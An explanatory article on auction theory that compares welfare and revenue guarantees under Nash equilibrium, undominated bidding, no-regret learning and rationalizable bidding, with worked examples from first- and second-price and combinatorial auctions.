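# Auction guarantees without Nash equilibrium: undominated bids and learning bidders

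## Auctions, dominated bids and what Nash equilibrium assumes

Auction theory studies how people bid under different auction rules, who wins the item and how much the seller earns. It usually predicts that bids will form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no bidder could do better by changing its own bid while the others keep theirs. John Nash introduced the concept in 1950, and the economist William Vickrey applied it to auctions in 1961. The prediction assumes that every bidder is right about what the others will do. A more recent literature, much of it from computer science, studies how well auctions perform when bidders do less, for example when they only avoid plainly bad bids or only learn from past rounds.

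### Two sealed-bid formats

In a sealed-bid auction each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), governments use first-price auctions to award public contracts and mining leases, while collectibles dealers and search engines have used the second-price rule. Online advertising has been moving towards first-price auctions. Google Ad Manager switched in March 2019 (Ipsen and Skoulakis, *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, 2026).

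A bidder's value is the most it would pay for the item. The winner's utility is its value minus the price, and a loser's utility is zero. Revenue is what the seller collects. Welfare is the total value of the items to those who win them. It also equals the bidders' utilities plus revenue, because the price subtracted from the winner's utility is added back as revenue. With one item, welfare is the winner's value, so it is highest exactly when a bidder with the highest value wins.

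The standard yardstick for lost welfare is the price of anarchy, which Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, define as the smallest ratio of equilibrium welfare to maximum welfare. A price of anarchy of 1 means that every equilibrium is fully efficient, and 0 means that there is no guarantee at all. (Some authors report the reciprocal, so their 2 is one half on this scale.)

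### Two auctions in which everyone knows the values

The simplest setting is complete information, where every bidder knows everyone's value. Write b for a bidder's bid, r for the list of its rivals' bids and u(b, r) for the utility that results. The bids form a Nash equilibrium if, for every bidder,

u(x, r) ≤ u(b, r) for every alternative bid x.

Bidders may also randomize, each independently of the others. The equilibrium is then called mixed, and the same condition applies to expected utility.

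Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, analyze a first-price auction in which Alice has value 1, Bob has value 2 and Bob wins ties. Suppose both bid 1.3. Bob wins and earns 0.7. A lower bid would lose him the item, and a higher one would only cost him more. Alice earns nothing, but she could win only by paying more than 1.3 for something worth 1 to her. Neither gains by changing their bid, so this is an equilibrium. The same reasoning works for any common bid from 1 to 2. Alice would outbid Bob if the common bid were below 1, and Bob would rather lose if it were above 2. Bob wins in all of these equilibria, so welfare is always maximal, but revenue can be anything from 1 to 2.

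Alice's bid, which is above her value, holds the price at 1.3. It costs her nothing as long as Bob matches it. If Bob bid slightly less than she expected, she would win at a loss of 0.3. If we assume no overbidding, meaning that bidders never bid above their value, only the equilibrium at price 1 is left.

Second-price auctions can have worse equilibria. Let Carol have value 1 and Dan value 0.5. If both bid their values, Carol wins and pays 0.5, and neither can do better by changing their bid. Now suppose Dan bids 10 and Carol bids 0. Dan wins, pays 0 and earns 0.5, the most he could get. Carol could win only by bidding more than 10, and she would then pay 10 for an item worth 1 to her. So this is also a Nash equilibrium, with half the maximum welfare and no revenue. If Dan's value were 0.01, the same bids would still be an equilibrium, with 1% of the maximum welfare. Dan's value can be arbitrarily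 close to 0, so the price of anarchy of the second-price auction over all Nash equilibria is 0. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) calls this well known and says it is why researchers on such auctions usually assume no overbidding.

### Weak dominance

Weak dominance makes precise what is odd about bidding 10 for an item worth 0.5. A bid is weakly dominated if some other bid never does worse, whatever rivals bid, and sometimes does better. Otherwise it is undominated. A bidder can apply this test knowing only its own value and the auction's rules, without predicting rivals' bids.

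In a second-price auction, bidding one's value (truthful bidding) weakly dominates every other bid. Vickrey gave the argument in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, the 1961 article that proposed the format. Let v be the bidder's value and p the highest rival bid, and ignore ties.

- Compare v with some lower bid b. The results differ only if p lies between b and v. In that case the truthful bid wins and earns v − p, while the lower bid earns nothing.
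- Compare v with some higher bid b. The results differ only if p lies between v and b. In that case the higher bid wins at a price above value, while the truthful bid loses the auction and costs nothing.

In every other case the two bids lead to the same result, because a winner's own bid does not set the price. So 0.5 weakly dominates Dan's bid of 10, and 1 weakly dominates Carol's bid of 0. If both avoid dominated bids, they bid truthfully and Carol gets the item.

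No bid is dominant in a first-price auction, because a lower bid raises the profit from winning but makes winning less likely, and the best balance depends on what rivals do. But a bid of 0 weakly dominates any bid above the bidder's value, which can lose money and can never make any. A bid of exactly one's value is also weakly dominated, because it always earns zero, while a slightly lower bid sometimes earns a profit. This causes a small problem in the first example, where Alice bids exactly 1 in the equilibrium that remains once overbidding is ruled out. The problem mostly disappears when bids must be in whole cents. The only pure equilibrium in undominated bids then has both bidders offering 0.99.

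### Private values and Bayes-Nash equilibrium

Bidders seldom know each other's values, so each rival's value is usually modeled as a random draw from a distribution that everyone knows. A strategy is then a function s that turns a value v into a bid s(v). The strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if each bidder's bid, for every value the bidder might have, maximizes its expected utility given the others' strategies.

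Take a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the rival bids half of its value. A bid of b, for b up to one half, wins whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b. Expected utility is therefore

(v − b) × 2b,

and it is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half of one's value is thus a best reply to a rival who does the same. Roughgarden and colleagues report that this is the only equilibrium. With n bidders the fraction rises to (n − 1)/n, a result of Vickrey's. The bidder with the higher value always wins. With two bidders the expected price is 1/3 (half of the expected higher value, 2/3), the same as in a second-price auction with truthful bids.

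This neatness depends on symmetry. If one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2, the weaker bidder, whose range is lower, bids more aggressively. Under Roughgarden and colleagues' equilibrium formulas, a weaker bidder with value 1 bids about 0.67 and beats a stronger bidder with value 1.5, who bids about 0.57. Nobody has a formula for most asymmetric cases.

Bayes-Nash equilibrium drops the assumption that bidders know each other's values, but it still assumes that they share a common prior, that is, hold the same beliefs about the distributions that values come from. It also assumes that they correctly anticipate each rival's strategy. Mistaken beliefs can change the bid that seems best. In the uniform example, someone with value 0.6 should bid 0.3. If the same person believed that the rival's value tended to be higher, with probability v² of lying below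 v, the best bid against the same rival strategy would be 0.4. Vickrey suggested that bidders might learn their rivals' strategies by watching many repetitions of the auction, or by studying an analysis like his own.

### Regret and the wider equilibrium sets

Watching repetitions is realistic in advertising, where the same firms may meet in auctions many times a second. Suppose a bidder has taken part in T rounds, bidding bₜ in round t against rival bids rₜ. Its regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single fixed bid:

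Regret = max over bids x of Σₜ u(x, rₜ) − Σₜ u(bₜ, rₜ).

Swap regret compares the bidder's record with the best replacement rule φ, which substitutes some bid φ(b) for each bid b that it used:

Swap regret = max over rules φ of Σₜ u(φ(bₜ), rₜ) − Σₜ u(bₜ, rₜ).

A bidder can have no regret relative to any fixed bid and still have swap regret. For example, a bidder in a first-price auction has value 10, bids in whole numbers and loses ties. Over four rounds the rival bids 2, 6, 2 and 6, and our bidder bids 5, 7, 5 and 7, earning 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 16. The best fixed bid is 3, which would have earned 14. But replacing every 5 with a 3 would have earned 20, so swap regret is 4.

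A learning rule has no regret if its regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, and no swap regret if the same is true of its swap regret. Neither is hard to achieve. Hartline's review *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) covers a standard rule called exponential weights, which picks bids at random and favours those with high past payoffs. With k possible bids, T rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret per round is at most 2√(ln k / T), which is about 0.04 for 100 bids and 10,000 rounds. The bidder has to know what each bid would have earned in past rounds, but needs no beliefs about rivals' values.

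Two equilibrium concepts match these two kinds of regret. Imagine a mediator who draws a whole set of bids from some joint distribution and privately tells each bidder its own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every bidder,

E[u(φ(b), r)] ≤ E[u(b, r)] for every replacement rule φ.

It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every bidder,

E[u(x, r)] ≤ E[u(b, r)] for every fixed bid x.

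No mediator is necessary. If each of the T rounds played is given probability 1/T, the coarse condition means that no bidder has positive regret, and the correlated condition means that no bidder has positive swap regret. If regret per round is small, the conditions hold approximately. The long-run average of play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria when bidders have no regret, and the set of correlated equilibria when they have no swap regret. Bidders may still keep changing their bids from round to round.

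Each set contains the one before. In a Nash equilibrium bidders randomize independently, if they randomize at all, so a bidder's own bid carries no information about the others' bids. Every bid it uses is already a best reply, no replacement rule can help, and the equilibrium is also correlated. And one possible replacement rule is to substitute the same x for everything, so a correlated equilibrium passes the coarse test as well:

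Nash ⊆ correlated ⊆ coarse correlated.

In general the sets differ. If Alice and Bob both bid 1 when a coin lands heads and both bid 1.5 when it lands tails, they are in a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because their bids move together. To show that a coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium, Hartline uses a version of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for ties. The players alternate between scissors against paper and paper against scissors, so each breaks even on average. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium because always playing rock would also only break even, and always playing paper or scissors would incur the tie penalties. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play paper can infer that the other has scissors and would switch to rock.

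A larger set of possible outcomes is a safer prediction, but a guarantee over that set can only be weaker, because it must hold even for the worst outcome in it.

### Why bidders might not play an equilibrium

One doubt is whether bidders know enough about their rivals. Ipsen and Skoulakis observe that in most natural cases a bidder has no information about the others' values. Search advertising makes this worse, because the set of competitors can change with every query. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2012), in *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions*, add that a small advertiser may be clueless about its rivals, while a bidding agency may understand them well. Vickrey had already criticized the first-price auction because bidders have to appraise the whole market, whereas in a second-price auction they need only appraise the item.

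Even well-informed bidders may fail to coordinate. In the first example, Alice might bid 1.5, expecting the equilibrium at that price, while Bob bids 1, expecting the cheapest one. Alice then wins at a loss of 0.5, and welfare is half of what it could be, although each bid is part of some equilibrium. How much this matters depends on the auction. The symmetric first-price auction with private values has only one equilibrium. For second-price auctions with independent private values and three or more bidders, *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (2004) shows that any effective reserve price (a minimum price that matters) leaves only one. This is probably because a bidder who always bids 10 now has to pay at least the reserve, even when it values the item at less.

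The remaining doubt is whether bidders can compute an equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even for two-player games, under standard assumptions, and Hartline argues that people cannot find an equilibrium if algorithms cannot. First-price auctions have more structure than arbitrary games, so researchers have had to determine case by case whether their equilibria are hard to find. They usually show that a problem is hard by proving it PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find, and an efficient algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem would give efficient algorithms for every problem in the class.

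*On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021) proved that finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when bidders hold differing beliefs about each other. *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (Chen and Peng, 2023) extended this to common priors, but only with an unusual tie-breaking rule. It also gave an algorithm that is fast for any fixed level of accuracy when ties go to a random top bidder. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that when values are correlated, even deciding whether an equilibrium without randomization exists is NP-hard. An equilibrium with randomization always exists, but *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026)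 proved that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete, with as few as three allowed bids.

These are worst-case results, and the hard instances encode artificial circuits that may look nothing like a real market. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms for finding equilibria when bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. The intermediate case, with independent values from different distributions, is still open. Computational hardness is therefore a weak objection to assuming equilibrium in the textbook symmetric auction, but a strong one when values are correlated. Correlated equilibria are much easier to find, and linear programming computes them efficiently even in the two-player games where Nash equilibria are intractable.

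## Assuming only that bidders avoid dominated bids

The weakest assumption one can make about a rational bidder is that it will give up a dominated strategy for one that dominates it. The bidder does not need to believe that its rivals are rational. In a single-item second-price auction, this assumption is enough for full efficiency because only truthful bids are undominated. Most auctions have several quite different undominated strategies, but a designer can still try to write the rules so that every combination of them produces a good outcome.

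### Algorithmic implementation

In *Single-Value Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov (2009) developed this idea for combinatorial auctions, where bidders want bundles of items. For example, the items might be links in a network, with each bidder wanting to connect two points and valuing every path between them equally. Both that value and the list of acceptable paths are private. Vickrey's auction extends to this setting and truthful bidding stays dominant, but the auctioneer would have to find the best allocation exactly, which is computationally infeasible. Under standard assumptions, no computationally efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√m of maximum welfare with m items, even if every bidder is honest. Some algorithms reach 1/√m, but in 2009 no known deterministic, computationally efficient auction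 with dominant strategies came close.

Babaioff and colleagues therefore stopped asking for a dominant strategy. In their definition, an auction is an algorithmic implementation of a c-approximation in undominated strategies if there is a set of strategies D such that:

1. Every combination of strategies from D yields at least 1/c of maximum welfare, and the auction runs in polynomial time (roughly, its running time stays manageable as the problem grows).
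2. For every strategy outside D, some strategy in D dominates it, and the bidder can find one in polynomial time.

"Dominates" here means only "never does worse". The search in condition 2 has to start from the strategy the bidder had in mind. Recommending the same good strategy to every bidder would not be enough, because a bidder might reasonably prefer one that it does not dominate. Bidders still have to choose within D without guidance and may regret their choice afterwards, but the welfare bound holds whichever strategy in D they choose.

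Economists already had a concept of implementation in undominated strategies, in which the designer lists the acceptable outcomes for each combination of preferences and wants undominated play to lead to them. Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, proved that practically any such list is achievable, but the proof relies on a trick. Sen (2021), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms*, illustrates it with an example in which a player always ends up with the alternative they like less. This happens because every message that would get them the better one belongs to an endless sequence in which each message is dominated by the next, so all of those messages are ruled out.

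Jackson's remedy was to require bounded mechanisms, in which every dominated strategy is dominated by an undominated one. This requirement removes most of the power of undominated-strategy implementation. *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation* (Carroll, 2014) recounts that a bounded mechanism can achieve a rule prescribing a single outcome for each combination of preferences only if dominant strategies could achieve it too. Any gain therefore has to come from allowing several outcomes for the same preferences, as an approximation guarantee does.

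Algorithmic implementation generalizes the economists' concept. D must contain every undominated strategy, or one that always earns the same, but it may also contain dominated ones, so the designer need not work out exactly which strategies are undominated. Algorithmic implementation adds the requirement that bidders be able to compute the improvement. Endless sequences don't help the designer avoid the welfare bound, because some of their members would have to be in D, where the bound must hold.

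### An ascending auction for bundles

The auction that Babaioff and colleagues built on this definition assumes that every value is at least 1. Each bidder starts with a bid of 1 and an "active bundle" containing all m items. A bidder that wins receives its active bundle, which can shrink but never grow. Each round has three steps.

1. The auctioneer goes through the remaining bidders from the highest bid to the lowest and builds a "greedy list" of bidders whose active bundles are small (at most √m items) and do not overlap. A bidder who is not a provisional winner may shrink its active bundle when its turn comes, to at most √m items that nobody on the list has taken.
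2. The auctioneer compares the total bids of three groups: the previous provisional winners, a group built around the highest bidder, and the greedy list. The group with the highest total becomes the new provisional winners.
3. Every loser doubles its bid or retires for good.

The auction ends when everyone still in it is a provisional winner. Winners receive their active bundles and pay their last bids.

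Suppose a bidder would pay 10 for either of two paths, has bid 4, and is losing because another bidder holds a link on one of them. It can commit to the unblocked path now and perhaps win at 4, but then it can never win the other path. Or it can keep both paths available and double its bid to 8. Which is better depends on what the other bidders do next, so neither choice dominates.

At a bid of 8, however, another doubling would take the bid above 10, so a bidder that is about to lose and does not commit to a path gets nothing. Committing to a free path can only help. D is the set of strategies in which the bidder never bids above its value, never retires while it could still afford to double, and commits to a desired bundle, if one is available, when it would otherwise certainly be eliminated. A bidder can turn any other strategy into one in D during the auction, with a quick check at each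 decision.

### Why the order of choices does not matter

Whichever strategies from D the bidders play, the auction achieves at least 1/(k · log²(v) · √m) of the maximum welfare, where v is the highest value and k is a constant. This makes it an O(log²(v) · √m)-approximation.

The proof first bounds the number of rounds, J. If a loser is still willing to double, its active bundle must overlap with some winner's. Since bundles only shrink, the two overlapped in every earlier round, so at least one of them was losing and doubled its bid each time. Neither can double more than log₂ v times, so J is at most 2 log₂ v + 1.

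Some bidders retire in a given round without having been in any of the three groups. In the best allocation among them alone, at most √m bidders can receive √m items or more, and none of these has bid more than the highest bidder. Each of the others receives fewer than √m items and would have committed to that bundle had it been free, so it must overlap the bundle of someone on the greedy list who bid at least as much. A greedy bundle has at most √m items, so it can block at most √m non-overlapping bundles. The retirees' bids in this allocation therefore total at most 2√m times the provisional winners' total. The retirees' values are at most twice their bids, and the winners' total never falls from one round to the next, so summing over the rounds multiplies the bound by about J.

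Another factor of J accounts for bidders who committed to a path that turned out to be wrong. Bidders who first shrink in the same round choose bundles that do not overlap, so they could all win together. There are at most J such groups, so the best one is worth at least 1/J of what all the groups together could have achieved.

The argument requires only that any bidder that retires has bid to within a factor of two of its value and has committed to an acceptable bundle if it could. It holds regardless of when bidders shrank their bundles or which paths they picked.

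The constants are poor, though. With 100 items and values up to 1,024, the proof's formula gives a guarantee of about 1/21,000. Selling all 100 items as one lot in a second-price auction guarantees 1/100, because the lot goes to the bidder with the highest value and at most 100 bidders could have won anything. For that range of values, the formula gives a better guarantee than the single lot only above about 3.4 million items. With 100 items, the auction itself guarantees at least 1/200, because its winners' total value is always at least half the highest value. The result is best read as describing how the loss grows with the number of items.

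*Impersonation-Based Mechanisms* (2006), by Babaioff and colleagues, avoids the extra loss with a different construction, for bidders who each want one particular bundle. Each bidder submits a bid and a chain of nested bundles. The rules ensure that the only false reports worth making are extra bundles larger than the true one. These don't weaken the result, so the auction keeps the full guarantee of the underlying algorithm. The 2009 paper left open whether undominated strategies ever allow a better approximation than dominant strategies.

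### Bidders who are unsure of their own values

Assuming only that bidders avoid dominated bids has a clear advantage over relying on dominant strategies when bidders are unsure of their own values. A firm bidding for a 25-year licence, for example, may know only a range for what the licence is worth to it. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2011), in *Knightian Auctions*, model this uncertainty by giving each bidder a set of possible values with no probabilities attached. In this model, one strategy dominates another only if it never does worse, whatever the rivals do and whichever possible value is the true one. In a second-price auction, a bidder whose value is between 90 and 110 can rule out bids outside that range, but no bid inside it is dominant.

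Auctions with dominant strategies exist in this setting, but they guarantee little welfare. Suppose a bidder can report the range 0 to 2 or the range 1 to 3. If the bidder's true value is 1 or 2, either report could be honest, so the two must be equally profitable at both values. This is possible only if they have the same chance of winning and the same expected price. The same argument applies to 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, and so on up the scale, so a bidder's report cannot affect the bidder's chance of winning. With n bidders, no such auction can guarantee much more than 1/n of maximum welfare, which is what giving the item to a random bidder achieves.

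Undominated bids do far better. If all bidders know their values to within a fraction δ either way, the second-price auction secures about

((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))²

of maximum welfare. With δ at 10% this is 67%. In the worst case an optimist with a range of 90 to 110 bids 110 and narrowly beats a pessimist with a range of 110 to 134. The optimist's true value turns out to be 90 and the pessimist's 134. No deterministic auction can guarantee more. With δ at 50% the figure drops to 1/9, although a randomized auction designed for that δ secures 5/9 with two bidders.

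*Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014) extends the analysis to several identical units. If bidders know only that each unit's value lies within a $100 range, a sale of ten units worth about $1 million each loses at most $2,000 of welfare.

### One percent of maximum welfare

These guarantees owe a great deal to the auctions' rules. In a first-price auction the same assumption about bidders guarantees nothing.

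Suppose that in a first-price auction one bidder has value 1 and bids 0.001, while the other has value 0.01 and bids 0.005. Neither bid is dominated, nor is any other bid above zero and below the bidder's value, because a lower bid could miss a profitable win and a higher one could overpay. The bidder with value 0.01 wins, so welfare is 1% of the maximum and revenue is 0.005. Lowering that bidder's value, and both bids to match, makes the welfare fraction arbitrarily small. The first-price auction's price of anarchy over undominated bids is therefore 0, compared with 1 for the second-price auction.

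A bid of 0.001 makes sense for someone who is sure that the rival will bid even less. But it is an expensive mistake here, because a bid of 0.006 would have won and earned 0.994. Avoiding dominated bids does not correct this mistake. Correcting it requires a further assumption, either about how bidders reason about one another (removing dominated bids repeatedly, or assuming equilibrium) or about how they learn.

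### Worst-case revenue

A seller can make the same cautious assumption about bidders and ask how much revenue it can count on. Yamashita (2014), in *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade*, assumes the seller has a probability distribution over bidders' values, which the bidders need not share. The seller rates each auction by its expected revenue when, for every set of values, bidders choose the undominated strategies that bring in the least revenue.

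Finding the best auction by this standard looks difficult. With dominant strategies, the revelation principle lets economists consider only auctions in which bidders report their values, but Carroll proved that no comparable simplification exists for undominated strategies in general. Deleting one player's unused strategy can make another player's dominated strategy undominated, and some problems with two players, each with two possible preferences, require arbitrarily many strategies.

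Yamashita gets around this by proving a ceiling on revenue. Whatever a bidder with a slightly lower value might do, a bidder with a higher value has an undominated strategy that does at least as well. Working upwards from zero, a bidder with value v must be left with a profit of at least

∫₀ᵛ q(x) dx,

where q(x) is its chance of winning with value x, holding the rivals' reports fixed. The seller can collect only what remains.

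With private values, second-price auctions with the right reserve price approach this ceiling as bid increments shrink, provided that the distribution is symmetric and meets a standard regularity condition. For two bidders with independent values uniform between 0 and 1, the reserve is 1/2 and expected revenue approaches 5/12 (about 0.417), compared with 1/3 without a reserve.

A reserve also raises the first-price auction's worst-case revenue, which is otherwise almost zero. Anyone with a value above the reserve r will bid at least r, because staying out is dominated. At worst, the item sells for exactly r whenever somebody's value exceeds r. In the uniform example, worst-case revenue is therefore r(1 − r²), which is at most 0.385. The second-price auction still earns slightly more.

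Mukherjee, Muto and Sen (2024) prove in *Implementation in undominated strategies with applications to auction design, public good provision* that a second-price auction with a reserve can be outperformed in revenue. In the construction that Sen describes, the winner pays either the usual second-price amount or its entire value, depending on which undominated strategies the bidders choose. The worst case is no better than in the second-price auction, so the result is compatible with the ceiling. The seller may earn more, but we can't predict how often from the assumption that bidders avoid dominated bids.

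Yamashita's result for interdependent values relies even less on dominant strategies. In an auction for an oil tract, for example, each bidder's value depends partly on what the others know about the oil. A bidder whose own information puts its value between 1 and 2 can rule out bids outside that range, but any bid inside it may be undominated. The second-price auction with a reserve still gives the highest guaranteed revenue if the earlier conditions hold for the lowest value that each bidder's information allows.

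The result on posted prices concerns the gains from trade between one seller and one buyer, not revenue. A posted price is fixed in advance, and the two trade if both accept it. Yamashita proves that the best posted price gives the highest guarantee of any mechanism if the gain from trade, weighted by its probability density, rises with the buyer's value and falls with the seller's cost. If the value and cost are both uniform between 0 and 1, the best price is 1/2 and the expected gain is 1/8. Trading whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost would give 1/6, so no mechanism can guarantee more than three quarters of the possible gain.

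In the private-value auction, the most cautious seller thus ends up with a familiar dominant-strategy design. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for sellers who know little about the distribution of values. In *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, they show that a second-price auction with a random reserve or no reserve matches the best worst-case revenue of any Bayesian mechanism. Yamashita's *Strategic and structural uncertainties in robust implementation* (2014) partly explains the similarity. With private values, implementation in undominated strategies is equivalent to Bayesian implementation that works whatever bidders believe about one another.

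A seller who assumes only that bidders avoid dominated bids cannot make use of what bidders believe about each other's values. *Mechanism design with possibilistic beliefs* defines a revenue target from those beliefs. The target is never below the second-highest value and is sometimes far above it, but no auction can meaningfully achieve it in undominated strategies.

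## Removing dominated bids repeatedly: rationalizable bidding

A bidder who believes that its rivals are rational can rule out more than its dominated bids. For example, if no rival will bid above its value, bidding more than the highest rival value only wastes money. The rivals can work this out too, which rules out further bids, and so on. The argument assumes common knowledge of rationality, meaning that bidders are rational, know that the others are, know that the others know it, and so on. Unlike Nash equilibrium, it does not require bidders to predict each other's bids correctly.

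A bid is rationalizable if it survives repeated removal of bids that are not a best reply to any belief about opponents' remaining bids. According to *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2009), it is well known that a strategy is rationalizable exactly when a player could use it while rationality is common knowledge. Equilibrium bids always survive, because each is a best reply to the others.

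### Two bidders with uniform values

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2000), in *Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, study a first-price auction in which bidders may offer any amount and know the distribution of values. Their version of the concept is called interim rationalizability because it treats each value that a bidder might have separately, and allows different beliefs at each. It also assumes that bidders give every positive bid some chance of winning. Let Rₖ(v) be the set of bids left for a bidder with value v after k rounds. R₀(v) contains every bid, and

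Rₖ(v) = all best replies, at value v, to beliefs in which a rival with value w bids within Rₖ₋₁(w).

When values are private, this is the same as removing weakly dominated bids once and then repeatedly removing bids that are never best replies.

Suppose there are two bidders with independent values, uniform between 0 and 1. The first round leaves the bids between 0 and v. In the second round, the most pessimistic belief still allowed is that the rival bids almost its full value. A bid of b then wins with probability b and earns (v − b) × b on average, which is at most v²/4. Under any other belief the chance of winning is at least as good, so the bidder can always count on earning v²/4. But a bid of b can never earn more than v − b, even if it is certain to win. No belief can therefore justify a bid above

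v − v²/4.

Later rounds repeat the calculation with the new upper bound Bₖ in place of the rival's value:

Bₖ₊₁(v) = v − max over b of (v − b) × Pr[Bₖ(w) ≤ b].

For a bidder with value 1, the bound is 0.75 after two rounds, 0.704 after three and about 0.69 in the limit.

| Value | Equilibrium bid | Upper bound after two rounds | Upper bound in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
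| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.433 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

A bidder with value 1 must therefore bid at least 31% below value, while a bidder with value 0.1 may bid only 2.5% below.

All low bids survive repeated removal. A bidder with value 1 can justify bidding 0.05 by believing that the rival will bid slightly less, or even less if the rival's value is very low. The rival could justify its bid by believing that its opponent will bid slightly less again. Since there is no lowest positive bid, this chain of beliefs can continue indefinitely.

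Bids above the equilibrium also survive. Since every positive bid below v/2 is rationalizable, a bidder may believe that the rival will bid just under the equilibrium. By the formula, this belief justifies any bid up to v − v²/2, which exceeds v/2 whenever 0 < v < 1.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that the same pattern holds for any number of symmetric bidders. Every positive bid below the equilibrium bid is rationalizable, and so are some bids above it for almost every bidder. The upper bound on rationalizable bids never falls as the bidder's signal (its private information about the item) rises. The proof also covers interdependent values, provided bidders expect rivals with higher signals to bid more. Without that assumption, a bidder might see winning as good news about the item's value and bid more than its own estimate.

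### Welfare and revenue with continuous bids

Repeatedly removing dominated bids lowers the upper limit on bids but doesn't raise the lower limit, so it adds little to the welfare guarantee. The previous section's first-price example, in which a bidder with value 0.01 beat one with value 1, uses only bids that are rationalizable in the uniform model. The price of anarchy over rationalizable bids is therefore still 0 if we consider each set of values separately.

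Averaging over the values gives a positive but low guarantee. In the worst case, everybody bids close to zero and bidders with higher values bid slightly less, so the bidder with the lowest value nearly always wins. With n uniform values, the lowest is 1/(n + 1) on average and the highest is n/(n + 1), so the auction secures only 1/n of the maximum expected welfare. For two bidders this is one half, while a lottery would secure three quarters. The worst case is the same for bidders who only avoid dominated bids, so assuming common knowledge of rationality does not improve the guarantee.

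Removing dominated bids repeatedly lowers the maximum possible revenue of a first-price auction but doesn't raise the minimum. With two uniform bidders, expected revenue can be anything from almost 0 to about 0.52, whereas the upper limit is 2/3 if bidders only avoid dominated bids. The equilibrium figure is 1/3, which is also what a second-price auction earns when bidders avoid dominated bids. A seller therefore can't tell from common knowledge of rationality alone which format will earn more. In an earlier version of their work, *Rationalizable Bidding in General First-Price Auctions* (2000), Battigalli and Siniscalchi add that the second-price auction is the better choice when there are many bidders, unless the seller is extremely optimistic, because its revenue is then close to the most that any rationalizable bids could raise in a first-price auction.

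### Bids on a finite grid

Dekel and Wolinsky (2003), in *Rationalizable outcomes of large private-value first-price discrete auctions*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, values and bids lie between 0 and 1 and are multiples of an increment d = 1/m, and tied bidders have equal chances of winning. If there are enough bidders, the only bid that survives for a bidder with a positive value v is v − d. The item then goes to a bidder with the highest value (unless everyone bids 0), and the seller receives almost all of that value.

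Bidders don't have to agree on the distribution of values. It only has to be common knowledge that their beliefs satisfy two conditions:

1. Every bidder thinks it possible that all the others have lower values (or, if its own value is 0, that theirs are also 0).
2. When the number of bidders n is large, a bidder with value v who learned that nobody's value exceeded v would give a probability below 1/(n(m − 1) + 1) to the event that m or fewer of the others share its value.

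Both hold for large n if values are independent and each possible value has at least some fixed probability.

The first condition removes high bids. Nobody with a value below 1 will bid 1, because they might win at a loss. Bidders with value 1 won't bid 1 either, since it earns nothing and 1 − d might earn something. Repeating this at each lower value leaves no bidder with value v bidding more than v − d (or more than 0, if v is 0).

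The second condition removes low bids. Let b be the lowest bid still available to bidders with value 1, and suppose that it is below 1 − d. Bidding b can be better than bidding 1 − d only if few others have value 1 and all of them bid b too. Let P be the probability that at most m others have value 1. In that event, raising the bid from b to 1 − d costs at most 1 − d. Otherwise the bidder faces more than m such rivals, who either outbid it or share a tie with it, and raising the bid gains at least d/n. Raising is therefore better if

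(1 − P) × d/n > P × (1 − d),

which rearranges to the bound in the second condition. Bidders with value 1 − d can now win only if nobody has value 1, so the argument applies to them in turn, and then to each lower value.

Suppose that there are three bidders, that values and bids can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and that each value is equally likely. Once the high bids are removed, bidders with value 0 or 0.5 bid 0, and a bidder with value 1 chooses between 0 and 0.5. For that bidder, a bid of 0 earns at most 1/3, because it can at best tie with the two others. A bid of 0.5 earns at least 0.352, even if every rival with value 1 also bids 0.5. So 0 is removed, and 0.5 is the only bid left for a bidder with value 1.

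Dekel and Wolinsky's general formula would require more than 30 bidders on this grid, though they remark that two are enough. But with two bidders, bids of 0 and 0.5 both earn exactly 0.5 against a rival who always bids 0, so removing the bid of 0 requires weak dominance.

Finer grids need far more bidders. If values are equally likely to be any whole number of cents from $0 to $1, the second condition holds only with roughly 16,000 bidders or more. This is probably much more than necessary, but at least about 70 are certainly needed. With fewer, a bidder with value $1 who expected everyone else to bid one cent below value would rather bid 98 cents than 99.

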